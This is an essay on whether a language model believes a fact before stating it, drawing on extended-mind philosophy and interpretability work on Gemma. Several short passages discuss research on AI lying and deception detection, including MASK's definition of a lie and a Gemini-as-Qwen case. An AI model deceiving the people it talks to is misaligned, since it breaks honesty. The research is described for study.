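# Dispositional belief in AI systems: does a language model believe a fact before it states it?

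## What is a dispositional belief, and what in a language model could be one?

A dispositional belief, or standing belief, is one that a person holds even when not thinking about it. A woman who learned at school that Paris is the capital of France still believes it when she is asleep or thinking about something else. At any given moment, most of a person's beliefs are like this. Language models, the AI systems that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, also name Paris when asked for the capital of France. We would naturally say that such a model had this fact before it was asked, but it is less clear whether the model believed it. The answer depends on what it takes to believe something without thinking about it, and on what exists in a language model when nobody is using it.

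Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does, where it often suggests faith or a tentative opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) says that to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be the case, and that an adult's beliefs include ordinary ones, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk. Most philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. An attitude is the stance someone takes towards a proposition. For example, one person may hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, another may doubt it, and a third may believe it.

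The encyclopedia illustrates standing belief with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, he has an occurrent belief, one that is active at the time. When he isn't thinking about it, he still believes it, but only dispositionally. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) suggests in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that "judgment" may be a better word for an occurrent belief.

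On a common view, memory stores a representation of the proposition, and the belief becomes occurrent when the mind retrieves that representation for use in reasoning. The distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief doesn't depend on this view. Some philosophers think that believing something is just having a certain pattern of tendencies, whatever underlies them, and they can also say that Harry has his standing belief. They have trouble explaining occurrent belief, because a passing thought is an event, and an event doesn't seem to be a pattern of tendencies.

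A person's judgment can also differ from their belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act and react as if they were not. Schwitzgebel argues that these people's occurrent judgment differs from their dispositional belief. If that is right, even a sincere statement is imperfect evidence of what the speaker believed beforehand.

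### Knowledge and confidence

I think *Are language models rational?* (2024) is right to reject as too simple the following argument that language models have beliefs. Models correctly answer the question about the capital of France, so they know the answer. Knowledge is belief that is true and well supported, so models have beliefs.

Calling a machine knowledgeable because it gives right answers does not show that any of its internal states is a belief, even if those states represent the world. Belief also differs from knowledge in that it can be false. A model that had picked up the idea that Lyon is the capital of France could believe it without knowing it, so a model's settled errors are as relevant as its correct answers to whether it has beliefs.

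Belief also differs from confidence, or at least does not obviously reduce to it. Philosophers express confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open and, on the standard account, should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. Lotteries make it hard to define belief as credence above some threshold. The holder of one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open, while believing outright, with less confidence, that their son is at school. The distinction matters here because language models produce a probability at every step, and it is tempting to read those probabilities as degrees of belief.

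### Dispositions

Fragility and solubility are standard examples of dispositions. A fragile glass tends to break when struck, and salt tends to dissolve in water. Striking the glass is the stimulus, or trigger, and its breaking is the manifestation. An object can have a disposition that is never triggered, so a glass that sits untouched in a cupboard for a century is still fragile. The simplest analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among others, defines a disposition with a conditional: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

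The formula has well-known counterexamples. A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, yet it still seems fragile; the packing masks the disposition. A dead electrical wire could be attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but only because the test gives it the property being tested for. Philosophers call such a device a fink. There are also mimickers, which make an object respond as if it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near somebody who hates the sound of styrofoam and is ready to tear the dish apart on hearing it.

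Some defenders of the simple formula accept that the wrapped glass is not disposed to break when struck, and say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. The drawback is that two internally identical glasses then have different dispositions because one of them is in a box. David Lewis looked instead for an internal property that, if the object kept it, would combine with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. This handles the wire case, though critics object that it doesn't explain the packed glass or the styrofoam dish.

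Similar cases arise with belief. In 1937, a Muscovite who believed Stalin's purges were wrong would have denied it if asked. A pupil can work out the right answer from the wording of a question without having believed it beforehand. So whether someone answers correctly, incorrectly or not at all does not prove whether they had a standing belief.

### What happens between prompt and answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. Developers train this function rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training runs the model on an immense number of examples and, when it makes mistakes, adjusts the strengths of the connections between its simple computing units, called weights. Ordinary use, including conversation, does not change the weights, though developers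 may later train the model further or connect it to a database of recent facts.

Software splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute new values from the lists and adds the results to them. The temporary values produced along the way, called activations, change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model examined in *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), has 34 layers, and each token has a list of 2,560 numbers after every layer.

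At the top of the stack, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one, often by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. The chosen token joins the text and the process repeats. The context is the text available at each step, including the prompt and whatever the model has produced so far. Many recent models first generate intermediate steps, called thinking or a chain of thought, which become part of the context for the final answer. A fact can therefore reach the answer from the weights or from the context. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a bare model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot app, and that people confusingly use "language model" for both.

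The unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so both have to come from the model's weights. The example goes back to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). Zahedi and colleagues followed it through Gemma using a lens, a tool that translates the activations at one token and one layer into the words they would tend to make the model produce. At the token "Dallas", the word "Texas" ranks high from layer 6 onwards and is the top word from layer 28. At the end of the sentence, where the answer has to appear, the lens gives "Texas" at layer 25 and "Austin" after that. The model's final output assigns "Austin" a probability of 92%.

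A word can be readable from the activations without affecting the answer, so the researchers also intervened. At layer 21 of the "Dallas" token, they swapped the part of the activations that the lens associates with Texas for the part it associates with California. The answer changed to "Sacramento", at 89%. This is good evidence that the model used Texas to get to Austin.

The 92% is harder to interpret because it is the probability that the next token will be "Austin", and some of the remaining 8% may belong to other ways of beginning the same answer. Having several ways to say that Austin is the capital of Texas does not lower a person's confidence that it is. We would therefore need a further argument to treat the 92% as the model's credence that Austin is the capital.

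Zahedi and colleagues also studied Gemma when it was prompted to reason step by step. On questions that only required retrieving a fact, the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in the activations before the model had written any reasoning in 89–92% of cases. The figure was 39–63% on questions that needed several steps, and on puzzles about ordering, the answer emerged only as the model wrote its last steps. So in one sense, a model often has an answer before it states it. If this is a belief, it is an occurrent one, because the answer is present in the activations once the model has processed the prompt.

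### Before the prompt

Before anyone types the sentence about Dallas, no activations carry the fact. The model may be working on someone else's request for a soup recipe, or its weights may be stored on a disk with no computation running. Even so, if someone loaded the weights and entered the sentence, the model would very probably answer "Austin". The sleeping woman is in a similar position with respect to Paris. She isn't thinking about it, but she would give the answer if someone woke her and asked. If she believes it while she sleeps, it is fair to ask why the model doesn't believe its fact before the sentence is entered.

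One view is that the model believes the answer before it is asked, and that its standing beliefs are in its weights. David Chalmers describes neural networks in roughly this way, with dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. Another view is that the model is only built to arrive at the answer when asked, and believes nothing about Dallas until then. On both views the model has a disposition to say "Austin", but they differ on whether having that disposition amounts to believing anything. The human case is also harder than it looks. Philosophers have argued since Andy Clark and Chalmers's story of Inga and Otto about what justifies saying that a person believed an address before recalling it.

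Whether a belief exists before it is stated matters in practice, most plainly for deciding what counts as a lie. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be untrue, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied on this definition, while someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not.

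Researchers who test AI systems for honesty use the same structure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, count a model's statement as a lie when it conflicts with what the model believes and is intended to make the receiver accept it. They identify the belief by asking neutral questions and checking that the answers agree. A model without beliefs could not lie in this sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) observes that deception, sycophancy and scheming have also been defined in terms of beliefs and intentions, and finds that highly capable models, unlike early ones, behave coherently enough for talk of beliefs to predict what they do. This is a reason to take such talk seriously, but it leaves open whether a belief also requires a particular kind of internal state, and so whether the model contained anything before the prompt that such talk could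 describe.

A belief that a model shows in one conversation also may not last into the next. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini in an opening instruction that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the idea that it was only following instructions. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it called itself Qwen. If the instruction had only masked a belief that was still there, as packing masks the fragility of a glass, Gemini's claim to be Qwen might have been a lie.

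## Why say that Inga believed the address before she recalled it?

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decides to see it. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) find it clear that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. The belief became occurrent only when she recalled it.

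Otto hears about the same exhibition. He has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He opens the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that he too believed this before he looked, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They add a Twin Otto, whose body is physically identical to Otto's but who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto will walk to 51st Street. If the two men already have different beliefs before they open their notebooks, the difference can't be in their heads.

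Inga is in the paper mainly for comparison. Clark and Chalmers expected readers to grant that she had the belief all along, and much of their support for this comes up only while they are defending Otto. Put together, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Inga walked to 53rd Street because she wanted to go to the museum and had a standing belief that it was there.
2. Before she recalled the address, the information was already in her memory, available to her thinking and ready to guide her actions.
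3. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays, and being available in this way is the role of a standing belief.
4. So Inga believed the address before she recalled it.
5. The address in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto, and it makes no difference that the notebook is outside his body.
6. So Otto believed the address before he looked it up.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that Inga believed the address before she recalled it. Premise 5 only extends the conclusion to things outside the head, and a reader can reject it without giving up any claim about Inga.

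Two of the premises need care. The claim about why Inga walked is better read as a claim about the best explanation of her walk, since simply asserting it assumes the conclusion. That explanation then has to be better than ones that leave out the standing belief. The argument also needs a role that information can play just by being ready for use. While Inga is thinking about lunch, the address in her memory isn't doing anything, so if information had to be at work to play a role, she would have no belief about the museum during that time.

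Smithies, in *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, gives a shorter version of the argument that takes Inga's belief as a premise. Having information stored in memory is a paradigm case of belief, so if anyone believes anything, Inga does. Many people will find this convincing, but it doesn't explain why stored information should count as belief.

### Reasons for the "before"

Beliefs don't seem to come and go with attention. Otto may use the same address repeatedly, and Clark and Chalmers think that saying his belief disappears whenever he puts the notebook away would miss the larger pattern. It would be just as odd to say that Inga's beliefs disappear when she stops being conscious of them. We also don't say that she loses them when she falls asleep or gets drunk. If she believed the address only while thinking of it, she would have gained and lost the same belief many times over the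 years without learning anything or changing her mind.

This shows that something lasts from one recall to the next. A sceptic can agree, but say that it is a memory trace that produces a new belief each time Inga uses it. We would need a further reason to call the trace itself a belief.

Clark and Chalmers's argument from simplicity looks like such a reason. Some critics say that Otto believes in advance only that the museum is at whatever address the notebook gives. We would then have to explain his walk by his desire to go, this belief about the notebook, and the entry itself. The notebook would appear in the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, which Clark and Chalmers call "one step too many". It would be equally pointless to explain Inga's walk by a belief that her memory contained the address. Clark adds in *Memento's Revenge* that she probably just uses her memory, without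 relying on any beliefs about it.

That is a good reply to anyone who says Inga had a prior belief about her memory rather than about the museum, but it does not answer the sceptic, who says she had neither. The sceptic's explanation is that Inga wanted to go to the museum, a stored trace made her think of 53rd Street, and she walked there. This is about as simple as the explanation Clark and Chalmers prefer.

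A better reply uses cases in which people act on a belief without thinking of it. Smithies imagines someone making morning coffee who is so preoccupied with plans for the day that they open the fridge without consciously thinking about what they are doing. The natural explanation is that they wanted milk and believed there was some in the fridge. They didn't recall this at any point, so a conscious belief can't explain the action instead.

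Smithies also discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert and a novice see a scarlet tanager. The bird looks the same to both, and both conclude that it is a scarlet tanager. The expert knows what the species looks like, while the novice is leaping to a conclusion because someone once spotted a tanager there. Only the expert's conclusion is well founded, even though she doesn't need to go over the bird's markings in her mind. If she had beliefs about tanagers only when she was thinking about them, it would be hard to say what made her conclusion better.

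These examples support standing belief better than the museum story does, because Inga recalls the address before she acts on it. But a sceptic could count any belief that is active in ongoing processing, conscious or not, as occurrent. The belief about the milk would then have been occurrent when the coffee drinker reached for the fridge. The example would show that a belief can guide action unconsciously, but not that the belief existed the night before, when it was inactive. To argue that it did, we would again have to rely on the fact that the information persisted and was ready for use.

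### How available must the information be?

Being ready for use is not enough to make information a belief, because people would then believe far too much. Clark and Chalmers ask whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it. They give no categorical answer to this and similar puzzles, but list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He uses the notebook constantly and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. He can get at the information easily. He automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

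Clark and Chalmers doubt the requirement of past endorsement, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. The requirement would also make a believer's history part of what it is to believe something. Clark's later list leaves it out. Wikforss (2014), in *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, points out that most ordinary beliefs would fail the requirement, because they are simple inferences from other beliefs and nobody has ever consciously considered them.

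Dropping the requirement of past endorsement, however, makes it harder to exclude cases like Lotte's, which Wikforss takes from Katalin Farkas. Lotte has downloaded a 37-volume history, with a quick search function, from a source she trusts completely. She can find any fact in it with little effort and will accept whatever she finds, but few people would say that she already believes all 37 volumes. Clark hesitated to drop the requirement because he feared that cases like this would open "the floodgates". Wikforss replies that we can't keep a requirement only to avoid an unwelcome result. If ordinary standing beliefs don't need past endorsement, but downloaded volumes do, then the volumes aren't standing beliefs. Smithies suggests a causal requirement instead, that whatever the person consciously endorses typically goes into the store. Otto's notebook meets this condition, but Lotte's download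 doesn't seem to.

In the comments on Ken Aizawa's blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers later explained that he and Clark meant the listed features as indicators that help to make Otto's case clear, not as necessary or sufficient conditions for belief. By "endorse" they meant, more or less, "occurrently believe". Aizawa asked about a person who has never had the thought that kangaroos cannot fly. Chalmers counted this as a dispositional belief, partly because it follows from other things the person believes. On a distinction that the philosopher Robert Audi drew, however, the person might only be disposed to believe it. Inga had learned the address, so her case doesn't depend on who is right.

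Aizawa's post also introduces Dotto, who always recalls the right name when he sees a face but never trusts the names that come to mind. In the discussion, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf suggested that Dotto remembers the names without believing that they are right. If so, storing information and retrieving it reliably is not enough for belief, because the person must also accept it. Wikforss makes a similar point about imagination. One person may imagine that she is going to the Oscars ball tomorrow, while another believes that she is going. The content is the same, but only the believer will buy a gown and conclude that she won't be at home.

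A person can believe a fact and still be slow to recall it. Clark and Chalmers describe Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind. She retrieves the address less efficiently than Inga does, but they say that she clearly believes it. They would be more reluctant to say so if she had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help. If Inga had stood on the pavement for ten minutes, trying 51st Street and then 54th before the right number came to her, she would have given the same answer in the end, but it would be much less clear that she had believed it all along.

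Reliance matters too. Clark and Chalmers compare Otto with the owner of a Filofax, a paper organiser. An owner who rarely acts without checking it is in much the same position as Otto. One who often acts without looking, or who answers "I don't know" when the answer is in the Filofax, has a weaker claim to believe what is written there. Otto would have a still weaker claim to believe the contents of a guidebook he consulted once. Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer, or one that depends on the standards of the people asking, but they don't think this makes the clear cases any less clear.

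### Is a stored memory part of the mind?

Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts that Otto's notebook plays a role relevantly similar to that of memory. If dispositional beliefs are part of the mind, then so is the notebook. Because this has worrying consequences, Gertler rejects the assumption that dispositional beliefs are mental states. On this view, the mind consists only of occurrent attitudes and experiences, so the address in Inga's memory is outside her mind, just as the address in Otto's notebook is outside his.

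An earlier draft, *The Narrow Mind*, sets out the argument in detail. The entry in the notebook affects where Otto walks only by making him think that the museum is on 53rd Street. If Twin Otto misreads his own handwriting and takes "51st" for "53rd", he will walk to 53rd Street, just as Otto does. Given what each man is thinking, the entry makes no further difference to where he goes. Taking the notebook away would change Otto's behaviour, but so would taking away the pavement. The same is true of Inga's memory, which takes her to 53rd Street only by making her think that the museum is there.

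Gertler also argues that it would be strange if standing beliefs could cause behaviour without an occurrent belief in between. Otto might program a robot with information from his notebook, and the robot might then hit his knee and make his leg shoot out. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the robot could contain some of Otto's beliefs and desires, so the kick would be Otto's action.

But the comparison with the pavement is weak. Otto could take the same pavement to either street, whereas changing the entry from 53rd to 51st would change his destination to match. A cause can also explain an effect through something in between. Inga's thought explains her walk, and her memory explains why she thought of 53rd Street rather than 51st. So we can't dismiss the memory as irrelevant to explaining what she did. This doesn't prove that the memory was a mental state, since Gertler agrees that it was a cause.

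Gertler's other objections concern where one mind stops and another begins. In one example, a demon controls the thoughts of a woman named Elsa. The demon is always present, its messages reach her without effort, and she can't help accepting them. She had also agreed to this earlier, when she thought the demon was virtuous. The demon seems to share the features of Otto's notebook, but when Elsa wonders whether something outside her mind is controlling her, the answer should be yes. In another example, Otto and his twin brother Ingo share a notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. They would then literally share beliefs, and neither would have special access to his own beliefs.

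Clark replies to the worry about access by saying that other people's inability to tap into our memories is only a contingent fact. Smithies doubts that this helps, because someone who tapped into Inga's memory would not learn her beliefs by introspection, as she does. The cases of the demon and the shared notebook don't directly challenge the claim that Inga had her belief, because her memory is her own. They would challenge it only if memory and notebooks should be treated alike. Someone who finds a difference between the two can agree with Gertler about Elsa and Ingo and still say that Inga had her belief.

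Clark and Chalmers anticipated a view like Gertler's and objected that it would reduce the self to "a mere bundle of occurrent states" and threaten its continuity over time. Gertler replies that a lasting organism could connect a person's thoughts without its stored states being part of the mind, just as a factory connects the cars it produces without being one of them. In a preprint of their paper, Clark and Chalmers mention that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had suggested treating internal memory as an external resource on which the real mental processes operate. They say this treats memory and the outside world alike, but suspect that it makes the mind too small. Clark later called restricting the mind to occurrent conscious processing consistent but unattractive.

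Of these objections to the "before", Gertler's point about explanation bears most directly on Inga. Gertler doesn't deny that people have standing beliefs, and allows that they are mental in a derivative sense, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thought. Inga may therefore still have believed the address before she recalled it, but that belief would not be part of her mind in the strict sense. If a language model turned out to be just like Inga, then on Gertler's view it would have had something like her memory before the prompt, but this would not show that it had a mental state in the strict sense.

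### Beliefs that change together

Weiskopf (2008), in *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, also denies that Otto has the belief, for a reason that doesn't apply to Inga. When one of a person's beliefs changes, related beliefs normally change too. Someone who believes that Sam and Max are married will usually believe that they live at the same address, and after hearing that the marriage is over, will expect at least one of them to move. Weiskopf calls this informational integration and treats it as part of the role of belief.

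A notebook entry, unlike a remembered belief, stays the same when its owner learns something that conflicts with it. Waldo has milder memory loss than Otto, so he writes some things down and remembers others. He writes that the museum is on 53rd Street, and later hears that it was demolished for a bypass, which he remembers. If he had also remembered that the museum café makes a good latte, he would stop believing that, but his entry about 53rd Street would not change. Otto might write the address on page 10 and news of the demolition on page 20. If both entries were beliefs, he would believe that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists, and it would be hard to predict what he would do.

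Wikforss agrees, and adds that Inga and Otto use the information differently. Inga wants to go to the museum and believes it is on 53rd Street, so she goes there. Otto has to find out where it is. To explain why he reaches for his notebook, we have to say that he doesn't remember the address, wants to find it and believes he wrote it down. Clark had argued that we could split Inga's recall into steps in the same way, but Wikforss replies that the extra steps don't help explain her walk, because an effort of memory only makes her standing belief occurrent. Wikforss also quotes Chalmers's 2008 concession that the natural answer to why Otto reached for the notebook is that he didn't know where the museum was.

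Clark had already answered a similar complaint, from Terry Dartnall, that a notebook is static while human memory is active. He accepts that notebook entries don't change in storage, but argues that what matters is how information guides a person's reasoning and behaviour once they retrieve it. If human memory had turned out to be inert storage too, he argues, nobody would have concluded that people had no beliefs. This is fair about storage, but it doesn't fully answer Weiskopf. If Waldo reads the old entry, forgets about the bypass and sets off for 53rd Street, what he has learned since has had no effect on what he does.

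Integration doesn't have to be perfect. Weiskopf allows for stubborn beliefs that no evidence will shift, and for slow, deliberate updating, which Waldo could achieve by checking every page whenever he wrote something new. Wikforss discusses people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. The belief responds to a powerful experience, because the relative no longer feels familiar. It also leads to further beliefs and some actions, although the person may never report the relative missing. Wikforss thinks this much connection is enough for belief. The store can also be outside the skull. Weiskopf imagines Wanda, whose external electronic memory device exchanges information continuously with her brain, and thinks the device's contents would be far better candidates for belief than Otto's entries.

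We can still say that Inga believed the address before she recalled it, and we have a better reason than simplicity to say so. What she learns about other things can change how she uses the address, which isn't true of a bare record. If she hears in the morning that the museum has closed, she won't set off for 53rd Street that afternoon, even if she hasn't thought about the address in between. This reason also adds a condition that the original argument left out. Information can be easy to retrieve and still not be a belief if nothing else the person learns would affect it.

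### The argument for a language model

We can now write a parallel argument about a language model and the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, adding the condition that Weiskopf's objection calls for:

1. When a user asks for the capital of Texas, the model answers "Austin" because it has the goal of answering correctly and a standing belief that Austin is the capital.
2. Before the prompt, the information was already in the model's weights, available for answering questions and for guiding whatever else the model does.
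3. The model accepts the information when it comes up, and adjusts its use of it in the light of other relevant information.
4. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays, and what premises 2 and 3 describe is enough of the role of a standing belief.
5. So the model believed that Austin was the capital before the prompt.

Premise 2 is empirical. Researchers can test how easily a model produces a fact and how many kinds of question elicit it, and the limits Clark and Chalmers set suggest what to look for. A model that needs extra steps to reach the answer may be like Lucy. One that produces it only after a long and carefully designed prompt is closer to the person who needs a psychotherapist, and one that often says it doesn't know resembles the careless owner of the Filofax. It should not matter that the weights may sit unused on a disk, since Inga still believes the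 address while she sleeps.

Premise 3 is also empirical, but what counts as passing the test depends on a philosophical choice. Suppose a user tells the model that Texas has moved its capital to Houston. The weights do not change, just as Waldo's notebook does not. But for the rest of the conversation the model may say that the governor now works in Houston, as we would expect of someone who had changed their mind. The model fails if a belief must be updated in the place where it is stored, but it may pass if Clark is right that what matters is how information guides behaviour when it is in use.

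The first answer alone can hide differences of this kind. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine models and found that the weight of a belief depended on the form of the evidence and on the question used to measure it. An ideal observer would keep one count of the evidence and answer every question from it. The paper explains the result by proposing that the models keep no such count and re-estimate the weight each time from the text they attend to. Two models, or one model given the same evidence in two forms, can therefore agree now and respond differently to what they learn next. This explanation is about evidence in text, so it may not apply to a fact as well rehearsed in training as the capital of Texas, but it is still a reason to test how a model responds to new evidence after it answers, as well as the answer itself.

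Premise 1 is partly empirical. In Inga's case, one standing belief can explain why she walks to 53rd Street, gives a tourist directions and corrects a friend who says 51st. We would have to find out whether a single stored state explains a model's various answers about Austin or whether the model learned them more or less separately. If it learned them separately, a standing belief wouldn't make the explanation simpler. The premise also assumes that the model has goals, but a chatbot that says "Austin" only states the fact, whereas Inga acts on her belief by walking somewhere. The comparison is closer for a language agent, a system that uses a language model to pursue goals, such as booking a hotel near the Texas state capitol. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a range of theories of belief and desire and concludes that almost all suggest such agents can have both. Otto's question also arises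 for an agent that keeps notes or looks up documents, and *Memory in the Loop* (2026) applies the notebook criteria to this kind of memory.

Premise 4 is philosophical, because experiments can show what role the information plays in a model but can't show that this role is enough for belief. If belief required past conscious endorsement, the argument would also need a premise that the model consciously endorsed the fact during training. *Are language models rational?* points out that a belief is defective if it is false, but some other representations are not. A person who imagines that Houston is the capital of Texas has made no mistake. Anyone who accepts premise 4 therefore has to explain why the information about Austin is more like Inga's memory than like something the model merely represents.

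## Is a disposition to give the right answer already a belief?

Inga could not have worked out the museum's address from other things she knew, so when she recalled it correctly, something about 53rd Street must already have been in her memory. Many correct answers don't require such a specific memory. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so anyone who knows this rule can quickly tell that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, uses this example to show that people don't already believe everything they can quickly work out. Unless you often think about divisibility, you probably had no belief about whether 112 is divisible by 3 until you added the digits. You only had a disposition to believe that it isn't, meaning you were ready to form the belief when the question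 came up.

Robert Audi's 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*, distinguishes already believing something from being disposed to form the belief. People often answer a question without having to think. In a passage quoted in Paterson's *Doxastic Dispositions* (2018), Audi says that the first explanation that comes to mind, that they already believed the answer, is not the best one, and that it leads many people to credit us with far more beliefs than we have.

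Paterson applies the point to an example from William Lycan about his wife, Mary. If asked whether she is less than eighteen feet tall, Mary would quickly say yes. She knows roughly how tall she is and can see at once that this is less than eighteen feet, which is enough to explain her answer. We might routinely suppose that she also believed it beforehand, but if we add a belief about eighteen feet, we will have to add others about nineteen feet, twenty feet and so on without end, and none of them will help to explain what she says.

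This argument from simplicity resembles the sceptic's argument that Inga had no belief about the museum until she recalled the address. But Inga could not answer without a memory of that particular address, whereas Mary would give the same answer about eighteen feet whether or not she had ever thought about it.

Audi's 1998 textbook, *Epistemology*, gives two examples from perception. Looking at a grassy field, Audi was justified in believing that it had more than 289 blades, but he came to believe this only when he picked the number arbitrarily while looking for a philosophical example. In the other example, a bird flies past while Audi is absorbed in conversation. If someone later asks whether he saw a blue bird, he may remember the sight and say yes. He may have formed the belief that the bird was blue only then, even though the information was already in his memory. A question can therefore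 work like the fink on the dead wire, by producing the belief it was meant to detect.

Someone who thinks that beliefs are dispositions might object that Mary already believes she is less than eighteen feet tall, since she would say yes if asked. Paterson, who also thinks that belief is a dispositional state, compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight. Dark lenses are disposed to reflect light differently from clear ones, and clear lenses have only a disposition to acquire that disposition. Similarly, Mary is disposed to form the belief but doesn't have it yet.

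The comparison works only if forming the belief changes what Mary is disposed to do, as sunlight changes the glasses. Such a change is hard to find, because if a form had given her height as eighteen feet, she would have noticed the mistake immediately, even if nobody had raised the question before. But someone who hasn't added the digits of 112 could easily miss the mistake in the claim that 112 is divisible by 3. So Audi's distinction is convincing for 112, but less so for Mary's height.

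### Remembering and working out

Suppose someone asks two people what 25 × 16 is, and each answers "400" within a second. Ruth used to sell postcards at 25 pence each in packs of 16, and remembers the answer. Tom had never thought about it before, but he knows that four 25s make 100 and that 16 is four fours. Ruth believed yesterday that 25 × 16 is 400. Tom could have worked it out then, but it would be odd to say he believed it.

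Neither speed nor effort explains the difference. Tom might be faster than Ruth, who left the market stall years ago, and Clark and Chalmers's Lucy believes the address although she is slow to recall it. Recall can also be hard work, and practised arithmetic can feel effortless. Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, points out that people may notice themselves reasoning when they answer a question such as whether there are bicycles on the moon. Astronauts left several vehicles there, so it takes a moment to rule out bicycles. Noticing this reasoning is some evidence that the person didn't already believe the answer, but the absence of any noticed reasoning is weak evidence that they did, since Tom might notice nothing.

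A person can also be wrong about where their own answer came from. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, discuss Kate, who is taking a history test. She reaches a question about the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, which she has memorised, but panics when the teacher announces that one minute is left. Suppose she writes "1603" and thinks she is guessing. If the date came to her because she had memorised it, she wasn't guessing. Some philosophers have used Kate's case to argue that a person can know something without believing it. Rose and Schaffer's title states the opposite view, that anyone who knows something at least believes it dispositionally.

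The causal route to the answer is more informative. Ruth recalls this particular product, which she has learned, while Tom works it out from other facts. The route is good evidence of what someone believed beforehand, but it isn't what makes Ruth different from Tom, because a belief can exist without producing the answer on a given occasion. If Ruth decided to check the product by multiplying, she would reach the answer by Tom's route, although she had believed it all along.

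Ruth has a memory of this product even when she is asleep. That fits what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* calls the storehouse view, on which memory keeps experiences and beliefs that may fade or become hard to reach but otherwise don't change. Prior storage best explains the difference between Ruth and Tom, but storage alone is not enough for belief. The sight of the bird was in Audi's memory too, and Dotto remembers names that he doesn't trust. Ruth also accepted the product as correct when she learned it and has relied on it since.

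We can sometimes see the difference from mistakes. If Ruth had misremembered the product as 420, she could still be right about 25 × 12 and 25 × 20. If Tom thought that four 25s made 105, he too would answer "420", but he would also say that 25 × 12 is 315 and that 25 × 20 is 525. The boundary between the two cases isn't sharp. If customers asked Tom for 25 × 16 every morning for a month, he would come to remember the answer, as Ruth does, and there might be no particular day on which he started to believe it.

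### Does anyone who believes p also believe "p or q"?

In logic, "p or q" is true if at least one of its parts is true. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France, and understands "or" in this way, will readily agree that Paris is the capital of France or it is raining in Lima. We could replace the part about Lima with any other statement, or keep adding parts forever, and nobody has considered more than a few of the resulting statements. Philosophers call a belief tacit if the person has never considered it but would immediately agree with it. One example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States.

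One response is to count all of these as beliefs. Schwitzgebel's example of Cynthia, who has a few beers in her fridge, shows why this is attractive. She presumably believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, fewer than 101, fewer than 102 and so on. She would agree with each of these claims, be surprised to learn that it was false, and rely on it when she acts. If beliefs are dispositions, a finite brain can have infinitely many of them, just as a glass that would break under a certain blow would also break under each of the infinitely many harder ones.

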